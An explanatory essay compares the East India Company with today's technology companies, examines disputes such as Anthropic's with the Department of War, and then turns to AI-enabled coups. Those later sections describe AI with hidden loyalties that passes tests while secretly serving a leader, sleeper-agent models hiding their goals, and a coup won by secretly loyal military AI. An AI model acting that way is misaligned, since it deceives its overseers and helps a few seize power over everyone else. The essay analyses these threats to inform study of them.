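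The Company's army was of little use against Parliament. The soldiers were in India, while the directors, the shareholders and the legal basis of the monopoly were in England. The Company also needed a loan. Its friends in Parliament protected it better than its army did. They helped it soften the act of 1773, and Burke blamed its connections and corruption for the acquittal he expected. The state eventually prevailed, but the first and last of the three main acts were 85 years apart.

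### Why such companies arose and disappeared

*Outsourcing Empire*, by Phillips and Sharman, argues that company-states were improvised. European rulers lacked the resources for their large ambitions overseas, so they let companies fight and govern at private expense. From the late eighteenth century, states grew strong enough to do this work themselves. People also came to see government and business as separate, so a company with an army no longer seemed legitimate. When European governments chartered colonial companies again in the late nineteenth century, they were less willing to share control of war and diplomacy, and most of the new companies were weak and short-lived.

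On this account, a company acquires a state's powers when a government wants something done that it can't do itself, and the company's wealth matters less. A poor country that lets investors run a city would then be a closer modern parallel than a rich country with very large companies.

Stern, in *The Company-State*, disputes the usual story that the Company was a business until Plassey turned it into an empire. He argues that its leaders had already been dealing with problems of government for a century. In a passage quoted in Whites Writing Whiteness' *The company-state and sovereignty*, he declines even to call the early Company "state-like" or "semi-sovereign", because he considers it a political body in its own right. The directors' letters support him. In 1689 they told their council in Bombay that revenue must "make us a nation in India".

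If Stern is right, the Company is a poor example of an ordinary business that outgrew the state. It had powers to make laws and punish people from its first charter, and conquest enlarged them. No technology company started with similar powers.

Srivastava adds a third explanation, based on the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders. She argues that the Company's wars and peace negotiations led it to see its authority as its own right rather than a privilege delegated by the Crown. In her account, rulers had tolerated overlapping authorities for centuries, but Parliament would not accept a rival claim to sovereignty from London itself. The directors defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" in 1698 but spoke only of rights in the 1770s. The change is suggestive, but people petitioning Parliament choose their words for effect, and the directors still cited the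 charter. The Company's insolvency is enough to explain why Parliament acted when it did.

The theory that sovereignty can't be shared was much older than Parliament's use of it. Thomas Hobbes complained in *Leviathan* (1651) that numerous corporations were like "lesser commonwealths in the bowels of a greater", and compared them to worms in a man's entrails. His remark covers corporations in general and directly follows a complaint about towns big enough to pay for an army, though Atal and colleagues present it as a warning about colonial companies. The East India Company later became big enough to pay for an army and had one, while today's technology companies are rich enough but have no armies.

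### The Company's powers and today's

*Concentration of Power in the Broligarch Era* (Michelotti, 2025) likens the leaders of the colonial companies to technology founders because both pursued growth, extracted labour and resources, and collected data. Most large organisations do some of these things, including many that don't resemble states, so comparing specific powers is more informative.

| Power | The East India Company | The largest technology companies |
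|---|---|---|
| Territory | Governed Bombay, Bengal and later much of India | Own land under a state's laws |
| Taxation | Collected Bengal's taxes | Charge fees and commissions |
| Courts | Ran courts that could punish people | Run appeals processes for posts and accounts |
| Armed force | 50,000 soldiers in 1769, by Clive's count | Employ security guards |
| Monopoly charter | Could have unlicensed English traders stopped | Have none, and face competition law |
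| Infrastructure | Maintained forts and trading posts in Asia | Run cloud services and satellites that governments use |

Some of today's entries come closer to the Company's than others. An app store's commission resembles a tax when a developer has no other way to reach customers, although a court can limit it. Atal and colleagues report that Facebook partly funds the police in Menlo Park, where it is headquartered, and has some say in their decisions. That influence is troubling, but the officers still work for the city.

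The Company was more powerful than today's technology companies on every count except infrastructure. It maintained the forts and diplomacy that English trade in Asia relied on, but ministers in London didn't need its equipment to do their daily work. American intelligence agencies now keep data on Amazon's computers. Technology companies may therefore have more power over their own governments through infrastructure than the Company had, and its history is little help in working out how such dependence ends.

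### Company towns and charter cities

Some technology investors want territory. Around 2010 the economist Paul Romer popularised the idea of charter cities, in which a developing country hands land to an outside administrator with its own rules. The entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan has since proposed "network states", online communities that would acquire land and eventually diplomatic recognition, which none has yet received.

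Starbase, in south Texas, is a well-known American company town. In May 2025, residents around SpaceX's launch site, most of them connected with the company, voted 212 to 6 to incorporate as a city. Its first mayor was a SpaceX executive. *Elon Musk's Starbase wants to expand in south Texas* (Leaños, 2026) reports that the city now wants more land and that landowners and activists fear for the environment.

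Starbase is legally an ordinary Texas city with an elected council, and the state legislature can change the city's powers. But SpaceX owns much of the housing and employs many of the voters, so a resident who loses a job there may also lose a home, and with it a vote in city elections. The company can influence who belongs to the electorate, much as a ruler might, though only in a very small town and within the limits Texas sets.

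Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, comes closer to a company-state. Its backers include the technology investor Peter Thiel. It is one of the special zones Honduras created where, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), foreign companies could administer territory with their own rules, courts and taxes. Honduran criminal law still applied in Próspera, and it had no army. The Honduran Congress repealed the law behind the zones in 2022, and the Supreme Court declared them unconstitutional in 2024.

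Próspera has continued to operate and, according to El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026), is consolidating its hold on its territory while pursuing a $10.7 billion arbitration claim against Honduras. The zones were nevertheless still legally void in September 2026, according to Cruz's *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026). That month, Próspera asked for talks after the state's legal office filed a complaint against two people linked to it, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026).

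Próspera uses rights under a trade agreement between Honduras and other states, including the United States, to resist Honduras's own courts, much as the East India Company used Mughal grants against the English government. This can give a company real leverage over a poor country, but the leverage depends on other states, since the claim would be worthless if governments stopped honouring such agreements.

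### Ciepley's Great Inversion

David Ciepley's history of the corporation suggests that rule by a corporation need not be undemocratic, though supporters and critics of these projects often assume it must be. In an interview with Paget-Clarke, in *Government by Corporation*, he traces the corporate form to Roman law, which Europeans rediscovered in the eleventh century. A corporation's members each had one vote and elected someone to manage their affairs. Towns, guilds and universities that adopted this form became "little republics" inside kingdoms. Democracies now charter business corporations whose workers have no vote, a reversal Ciepley calls the "Great Inversion".

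The East India Company went through part of this change. It began in 1600 as a guild whose members formed a new partnership for each voyage. In 1657 it copied its Dutch competitor and became a single firm with permanent capital, which could grow large enough to fight for trade routes. The merchants became outside stockholders and kept their votes. The apprentices, who in a guild could hope to become members, became employees.

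*Beyond Public and Private* (Ciepley, 2013) describes corporations as "franchise governments" because their authority over the people inside them comes from the state. The state can attach conditions to that authority, such as votes for workers. Corporations are therefore undemocratic because of the charters that states now issue, and legislators could change those charters without abolishing corporations.

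The phrase "Great Inversion" oversimplifies this history. The Company became a stockholders' firm under Oliver Cromwell, long before Britain was a democracy. Modern democracies also didn't exactly choose authoritarian corporations. Until the mid-nineteenth century, a British or American business normally received a charter only if its activity clearly benefited the public, according to The Hedgehog Review (2019). Davoudi, McKenna and Olegario explain that general incorporation laws then ended this practice. Founders can now register a company without showing any public purpose, and they largely decide who votes.

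The older corporations were also democratic only for their members. In the mid-eighteenth century, anyone with £500 of East India Company stock had one vote, and owning more brought no extra votes, at least officially. Under this rule, the Company's shareholders had a far more equal say than Meta's do today. *Corporate Disenfranchisement* (2026) describes the Company's governance as robustly participatory. But the millions of people the Company taxed in Bengal had no say, and reforming shareholders' voting rights would not have given them one.

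## Who prevails when a technology company and a government conflict?

The East India Company lost to Parliament despite its army. Technology companies have no armies, but governments rely on some of them for payments, communications and software that would take months or years to replace. Three conflicts since 2020 help show how much leverage that reliance gives a company in a dispute with a government.

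### Jack Ma and Ant Group

In October 2020 Ant Group, the Chinese company that runs the payment app Alipay, was about to sell at least $34 billion of shares in what would have been the largest stock market listing ever. Jack Ma, the founder of its affiliate Alibaba, controlled just over half of Ant's votes. On 24 October he told a financial conference in Shanghai that China's banks had a pawnshop mentality and that its regulators were holding back innovation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to start.

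The penalties continued for almost three years. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), and the central bank told Ant to become a financial holding company under its supervision. In January 2023 Ant announced a new voting structure that cut Ma's share of the votes from more than 53% to about 6%. Six months later, regulators fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan (nearly $1 billion). Ant then offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, down from roughly $315 billion before the cancelled listing. The drop was more than 200 times the fine on Ant, although part of it reflected a wider slump in Chinese technology shares.

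Ant had plenty of infrastructural power. Alipay had about a billion users, and Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans. But Ant couldn't withdraw either service without destroying its own business, and its licences, staff, computers and founder were all in China. Ma didn't fight the measures in court. He stayed out of public view for almost three months and later spent long periods abroad.

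Regulators had a good reason to act. Banks and other investors supplied about 98% of the money for Ant's consumer loans, so they carried most of the risk while Ant collected fees. Draft rules published on the day of the summons would have required online lenders to fund at least 30% of each joint loan. But the timing suggests that the government may also have been punishing Ma for his speech, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping had personally decided to stop the listing.

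The conflict hurt the government as well. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value during the wider crackdown, and by 2023 officials were trying to win back private investors. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a televised meeting of business leaders. Ma's majority of the votes at Ant had protected him from his colleagues but not from the state, and by then he no longer controlled the company.

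### Starlink in Ukraine

Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Elon Musk for SpaceX's Starlink satellite service, and Musk switched it on within hours. Ukraine's army soon used it to direct artillery and fly drones. SpaceX could therefore affect the war by deciding where Starlink worked, and Ukraine had no comparable alternative.

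Writers often confuse two incidents from the autumn of 2022, one off Crimea and one around Kherson. Off Crimea, Ukrainian sea drones lost their Starlink connection as they approached the Russian fleet. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote in 2023 that Musk had secretly told engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on because he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account to match Musk's.

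Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk ordered an actual shutdown around Kherson while Ukraine was retaking territory. It cited three people familiar with the order and said that staff had deactivated at least a hundred terminals. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In her essay for Atal and colleagues' collection, Alina Utrata writes that Musk disabled the satellites in 2022 to thwart a planned counteroffensive, which fits Reuters' account of Kherson but not Isaacson's corrected account of the Crimean incident.

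Even by Musk's own account, a foreign businessman decided whether Ukraine's army could communicate in a particular place, and the Ukrainian government could only ask him to reconsider. The United States had little immediate recourse either. In the same collection, Erin Lockwood quotes a senior Pentagon official who recalled that "it wasn't like we could hold him in breach of contract".

The Pentagon dealt with this by becoming a customer. In September 2022 SpaceX had told the Pentagon that it could no longer pay for Ukraine's service, which it expected to cost almost $400 million over the next year. Musk dropped the demand for Pentagon funding in October after the press reported it, but in June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine. The Pentagon gained contractual rights it had previously lacked, and SpaceX gained revenue, so neither clearly gave way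 to the other.

In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink if it didn't agree to a deal over its minerals. Musk denied the story. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler, in their contribution to Atal et al., describe the episode as a threat by Musk, but Reuters attributed the threat to the negotiators. If Reuters was right, one government was using a company's system to put pressure on another.

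European governments have responded by slowly building an alternative. In December 2024 the European Union signed a contract for IRIS², a network of about 290 satellites that it expected to bring into service around 2030, eight years after the invasion. Ukraine still depends on Starlink. In early 2026 it worked with SpaceX to block terminals that Russian troops were using, so the company's control over access can also help a government that doesn't control the network itself.

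### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, began with a contract. Judge Rita Lin recounted the dispute's history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

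In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about citizens.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting with Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

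Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March, and the department then gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

These measures went far beyond a customer's refusal to buy, since few customers besides a government can order thousands of other companies to stop buying too. Cancelling the agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years. The company told Lin that the full measures could reduce its revenue in 2026 alone by several billion dollars, because military contractors would also leave. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence against this estimate.

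Anthropic had much less leverage than the department claimed. A memorandum supporting the designation warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found undisputed evidence that it couldn't. Once the department has a copy of Claude on its systems, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what people ask it. SpaceX, by contrast, runs Starlink continuously and can switch it off. Anthropic could refuse to supply Claude on the department's terms, but the department had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the ban.

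The department's concern still had some basis. A model can refuse a request because of how its developer trained it, even if no one intervenes at the time. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memorandum, also said that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its two restrictions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology. Such uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a poor reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

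A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had designated it under two laws. On 27 August Lin struck down one designation and ruled against both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising them. Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April the White House was discussing how to collaborate on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

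On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, according to the New York Post's *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail.

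Michael's email and the earlier threat to compel supply are hard to explain if officials feared sabotage. They fit better with the fear that the appeals court accepted, because an official can want a product badly and still worry that it will refuse an order. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the appeals judges had also declined in April to suspend the designation, because they thought keeping courts out of military procurement during a war mattered more than one company's financial losses.

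On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was likely to appeal against Lin's decision as well. At the end of November 2026, the department could exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling blocked the wider ban and boycott.

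Anthropic has kept its two restrictions and lost the department's business. The department has not obtained Claude on its own terms and so far has been unable to enforce the boycott. Unlike Ma, Anthropic could sue its government, win part of the case and then sell shares to the public, because it was protected by judges, who are also part of the state.

| | Ant Group | SpaceX in Ukraine | Anthropic |
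|---|---|---|---|
| The company's leverage | Ran payments and loans for a vast number of people | Ran communications that the army couldn't replace | Could refuse to supply Claude on the department's terms |
| The government's leverage | Licences, fines and police | Ukraine had almost none; Washington could offer contracts | Could ban Claude and press other companies to drop Anthropic |
| The government's cost | Investors' confidence | Payments, and years spent building alternatives | Loss of Claude and defeat in one court |
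| Who gave way | Ant and Ma | Ukraine had to accept Musk's decisions | Neither, on the two disputed restrictions |

### Rivals, conscripts or captors

Ian Bremmer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021 that the world is becoming "technopolar", with the largest technology companies holding a form of sovereignty over digital spaces that governments don't fully control. The case of Starlink supports his view, since a company had more say than Ukraine's government over where the Ukrainian army could communicate. The case of Ant is strong evidence against it, because a company that served a billion people lost its listing ten days after its founder's speech.

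Stephen Walt replied in *Foreign Policy* that states would remain dominant. The Ant case supports him, but Starlink shows that his view fits a company's home government much better than a foreign government that depends on the company's services. SpaceX had few people or assets in Ukraine for the Ukrainian government to seize, while its headquarters, factories and most of its launch sites were in the United States.

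By 2025 Bremmer was describing technology companies' power as fusing with the state's. Musk's months at the Department of Government Efficiency fit this description, as does the reported threat over Ukraine's minerals, in which a government used a company's satellites as leverage. But Anthropic was fighting the administration in court while OpenAI supplied it. A government can work closely with some companies and punish others, and the punishment gives the rest a reason to cooperate.

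In Atal and colleagues' collection, Taggart and Schindler argue that companies are back under national direction. They cite Intel, which embraced American industrial policy in the hope of subsidies, and SpaceX and OpenAI, which sought military partnerships. Anthropic had sought military work too, and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act came close to literal conscription. But he didn't carry out the threat, and national strategy doesn't explain why the administration would try to cripple a leading American AI company while competing with China. Lin's finding that officials wanted to make an example of a critic explains it better.

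The Starlink case supports Utrata's idea of computer capture, since Musk could refuse or withdraw the service without any Ukrainian official's agreement. Anthropic had no comparable means of cutting off service, but Hegseth still accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Governments that fear infrastructural power may therefore act against a company before it has any, which makes such power harder to acquire.

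No single interpretation fits all three cases. The outcomes depended more on whether the company was within the government's reach and how quickly the government could replace it. The Department of War allowed 180 days for removing Claude, whereas Europe expected to wait until about 2030 for its alternative to Starlink. Three famous conflicts can't establish a general rule, though. In most disagreements, one side gives way in private before anyone makes a public threat, and those cases might look quite different.

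### What Washington can do now

The American government has since gained more leverage over AI companies. On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court's ruling, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

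Outside audits could be a valuable check on companies that otherwise judge their own safety. But Congress has not written these commitments into law, so an administration may have more freedom to change what it expects or to press one company harder than another. Companies also know from Anthropic's experience that they can suffer for refusing, so the commitments' voluntary status is less reassuring than it would have been a year earlier.

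The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to provide information. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. Later that month, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The investigation also covers OpenAI, which supplies the Department of War, and this is evidence that it is not simple revenge on Anthropic. Anthropic has said that the investigation could lead to changes in how its models are designed, which would give the government more lasting influence than a fine.

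### Who gains the power a company loses

When a government limits a company, it may gain the power the company loses. Chinese regulators ended one man's control of Ant and the state's hold over the company grew, but Alipay's users gained no say in how it was run. If Anthropic had accepted the department's terms, it would have given up a restriction on the mass surveillance of Americans, and only existing law would have limited what officials did with Claude.

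Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" is still serious. Voters didn't choose Amodei, and a company that forbids mass surveillance this year could permit it next year. But Hegseth wanted to move the decision to the executive branch when, by Nord and colleagues' measure, legislative constraints on the American executive were at their weakest in more than a century. Congress could settle the matter by passing a law on surveillance and autonomous weapons, binding on the department and all its suppliers.

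Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for the concentration of power through AI, and the warning applies to governments as much as to companies. Anyone who compares a company's leader with an authoritarian ruler therefore has to consider the actual government that would restrain that leader, and how well courts and legislators can restrain that government. For example, an audit of an AI company could spread power if the auditors published their findings, or concentrate it if only the White House saw them.

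## What changes if AI replaces the people a ruler or company leader depends on?

Leaders of countries and companies have always needed many other people's cooperation. Davidson and colleagues write that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this need spreads power through society. Ceauşescu fell after Romania's army refused to keep using force for him, and OpenAI's staff reversed Sam Altman's dismissal by threatening to leave. Writers on AI risk argue that advanced AI could do such people's work, which would remove a limit on leaders that doesn't depend on any constitution.

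The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours. A leader with an AI workforce would not have to convince so many people that a project was acceptable. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei applied this argument to repression. He wrote that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be.

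Davidson and colleagues assume AI far more capable than today's. It would surpass the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, persuasion and weapons design, and could control robots able to replace soldiers.

### Loyalty and access

In an AI-enabled coup, AI takes the place of human supporters. Davidson and colleagues think three things would make such a coup more likely: AI that is loyal to an office-holder, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

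A head of state could demand loyal AI openly. In one scenario, designers train robot soldiers to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so the robots carry out some unlawful orders. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the podcast AXRP, Davidson said that American soldiers are strongly committed to the Constitution. He thought a robot army that simply obeyed the president would violate the Constitution's intention, but he wasn't confident that its text would forbid one. AI that obeys whoever holds an office should also obey an elected successor, but the incumbent could order it to prevent the succession.

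Hidden loyalties would be more useful to someone who can't demand obedience openly, such as a company's leader. The AI would behave normally in tests while secretly serving that person's interests. If AI systems built their own successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and it might eventually reach systems used by the army. Researchers have demonstrated "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. This makes hidden loyalties believable, but deceiving an army's own testers would be much harder.

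Exclusive access gives a few people far better AI than anyone else has. They might use it to plan political strategy, influence officials or find gaps in a constitution's safeguards. It would also help them give AI systems hidden loyalties that less capable auditors couldn't detect.

Plotters could seize power by controlling only part of a country's military AI. In Naunihal Singh's account of coups, most officers want to be on the winning side, so a small force can succeed if the others stand aside. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter could succeed with the secret loyalty of 10% of the military AI if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Building military AI to do nothing in such a crisis would therefore help whoever controlled the systems that did act, even though inaction might seem the safest behaviour.

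### Shrinking the winning coalition

In the earlier example from selectorate theory, the selectorate (S) was one million people and revenue (R) was $1 billion. The leader paid each member of the winning coalition (W) R/S, or $1,000, and kept the rest. AI that does the coalition members' work makes W smaller.

| Supporters the leader needs | Cost of keeping them | What the leader keeps |
|---|---|---|
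| 500,000 | $500 million | $500 million |
| 1,000 | $1 million | $999 million |
| 1 | $1,000 | $999,999,000 |
| 0 | Nothing | $1 billion |

Once the coalition is small, shrinking it further saves the leader very little money. Going from 1,000 supporters to one saves $999,000, or about 0.1% of revenue. But it could change what the leader spends on everyone else. In the earlier choice between $1 million in private rewards and clean water worth $50 to each person, a single supporter would get the whole $1 million by choosing the rewards, so the leader would have no political reason to provide the water. There might still be an economic reason, such as keeping taxpayers healthy.

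The algebra becomes implausible before W reaches zero. The last supporter's loyalty costs only $1,000 if any of the other 999,999 people could take that supporter's place. But the last supporter might be the only engineer who can maintain the army's AI, and could then demand almost anything. A ruler who replaced a thousand officers with machines and one engineer might be less secure than before.

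The theory no longer applies to a ruler with no supporters. A challenger can promise each supporter at most R/W, which is undefined when W, the number of supporters, is zero. The theory also explains a leader's survival by whether supporters stay or defect, and this ruler has none. It therefore gives no reason to think such a ruler would be the safest. A challenger wouldn't need supporters either, only control of the machines. The ruler's survival would depend on who could give the AI instructions, change its training or cut off its electricity.

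Selectorate theory also leaves out the possibility that people will refuse orders. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 100 people, each of whom has an independent 2% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that all of them comply is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. With ten people it is about 82%, and with one it is 98%. A leader could therefore escape much of this restraint long before AI replaced everyone. In practice people's decisions aren't independent, because one refusal can encourage others and general obedience can discourage refusal.

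Replacing a company's staff with AI gives more power to whoever controls the AI, which in some companies would be the board rather than the chief executive. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had enough votes to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run the company without its staff, who threatened to leave. If AI had been able to do the staff's work, that threat would have meant little and the dismissal would probably have stood. At SpaceX, Elon Musk has the deciding vote on his own removal. The staff's ability to leave is one of the few restraints on him, and AI would weaken it.

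### From a coup to lasting control

Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration has three parts. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A successful coup in one country would not by itself meet this definition. Neither would a company that dominated the AI market without severely disempowering most people, politically or economically, or a dictator who used AI for surveillance but could still fall to a rebellion.

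Stead and Hobbs's parallel between a ruler's coalition and a company's board concerns the third part, entrenchment. If AI replaced either group, the people best placed to remove the leader would be gone. For dictators, this would rule out removal by insiders, the most common way they lost power in Svolik's count. Other limits on a leader's power could disappear too. Rivals might never catch up with the leader's AI, and AI could go on enforcing a ruler's values after the ruler's death.

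Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, describes three routes to extreme concentration of power in her article for 80,000 Hours: power grabs, economic forces and epistemic interference. She expects them to reinforce one another. No single institution today makes all the important decisions, so even a group that seized a powerful government would need to gain more power to reach that extreme.

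Economic forces could make one company or country richer than the rest of the world combined. Suppose, using invented growth rates, that a company starts with 1% of world output and doubles its output every year while everything else grows by 3%. It would produce half of the world's output after about seven years and 99% after about fourteen. But suppliers could refuse to sell it energy, land or chips, and governments could tax it or break it up. Hadshar acknowledges many such complications but thinks the outcome is still possible for an actor with a monopoly on the best AI.

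Epistemic interference is damage, deliberate or not, to people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. Companies may hide what their AI can do, events may move too fast to follow, and advice from AI systems may favour the companies that built them. Secrecy protects leaders here much as in Svolik's model, where allies can't punish a power grab they can't recognise. Hadshar considers this the least studied of the routes, and her examples are possibilities, not measured effects.

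### The conditions in December 2026

Some of these conditions already exist in a weak form. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, and sometimes restrict access for longer. In spring 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. It let selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, use the model to repair their own systems first. This was a sensible precaution, but it also meant a private company decided who could prepare for a new kind of attack. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, that Mythos proved AI models had become tools of national strategic importance.

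However, no developer has a large and lasting lead. The leading American companies are months apart, and Chinese open-weight models follow some months later, so a capability rarely stays exclusive to one company for long. A lead of a few months matters more the faster AI improves.

The best evidence on that question comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR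 tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

If all developers improved at 1.9 times the old rate, a three-month lead would equal almost six months of progress at the old rate. If only the leader sped up, its lead would grow each year by nearly eleven months of progress at the old rate. METR's results don't establish that Anthropic is increasing its lead this way. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, but the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

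The estimates also depend on the method, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower. But METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI, less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or that new bottlenecks could appear.

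Outsiders can't check most of this and have to rely on a few people's reading of the evidence. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a reasonable commercial and safety concern, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

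AI companies are probably closer than governments to being able to replace their own staff. Amodei wrote in June that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Armies still rely on people, and replacing them would take physical machines as well as software. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues cited a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to operate, which mass production might reduce to less than $1. They also said that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks. A company that had automated its research would still depend on Nvidia's chips, other people's data centres and a government that allowed it to operate.

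### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi survey of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks over the next five years from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Power centralisation averaged 3.47, fourth behind three risks tied at 3.49.

The experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies continued their existing practices, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 25%. They put the chance at 11% with practical, cost-effective precautions. Power centralisation was among the three greatest concerns of 23.5% of the experts, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

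The 18% covers more than the chance of an AI-enabled coup, because the full category, "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", also includes growing inequality. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion or an equivalent intangible harm, such as authoritarian lock-in. A $100 billion loss is far less unusual than a permanent dictatorship, and Ant Group's estimated value fell by more than twice that amount after its cancelled listing. An expert could therefore give a high rating while considering a coup very unlikely.

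For most of the risks, the experts held governments and developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for prevention. This is awkward in the case of power centralisation, because heads of state and leaders of AI companies are also the most likely to benefit from it.

### Rivals, resistance and disobedient machines

Competition is the most obvious reason to doubt that a small group could take control. It is a good answer to the worry that one group will have exclusive access to powerful AI, but it doesn't address the AI's loyalty to whoever controls it. If several companies have similar AI, a company that tries to take control will face equally capable opponents. AI might also spread further if running models well came to matter more than expensive training. But an excellent open-weight model still wouldn't give a citizen any soldiers, because, as Davidson told AXRP, other people can't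 install their own AI on robots the government controls.

Competition between countries would not necessarily protect the people inside them. Amodei warns that several powers with advanced AI could be unable to defeat one another but still able to repress their own populations. Preventing one company or country from dominating the world might therefore still leave several dictatorships.

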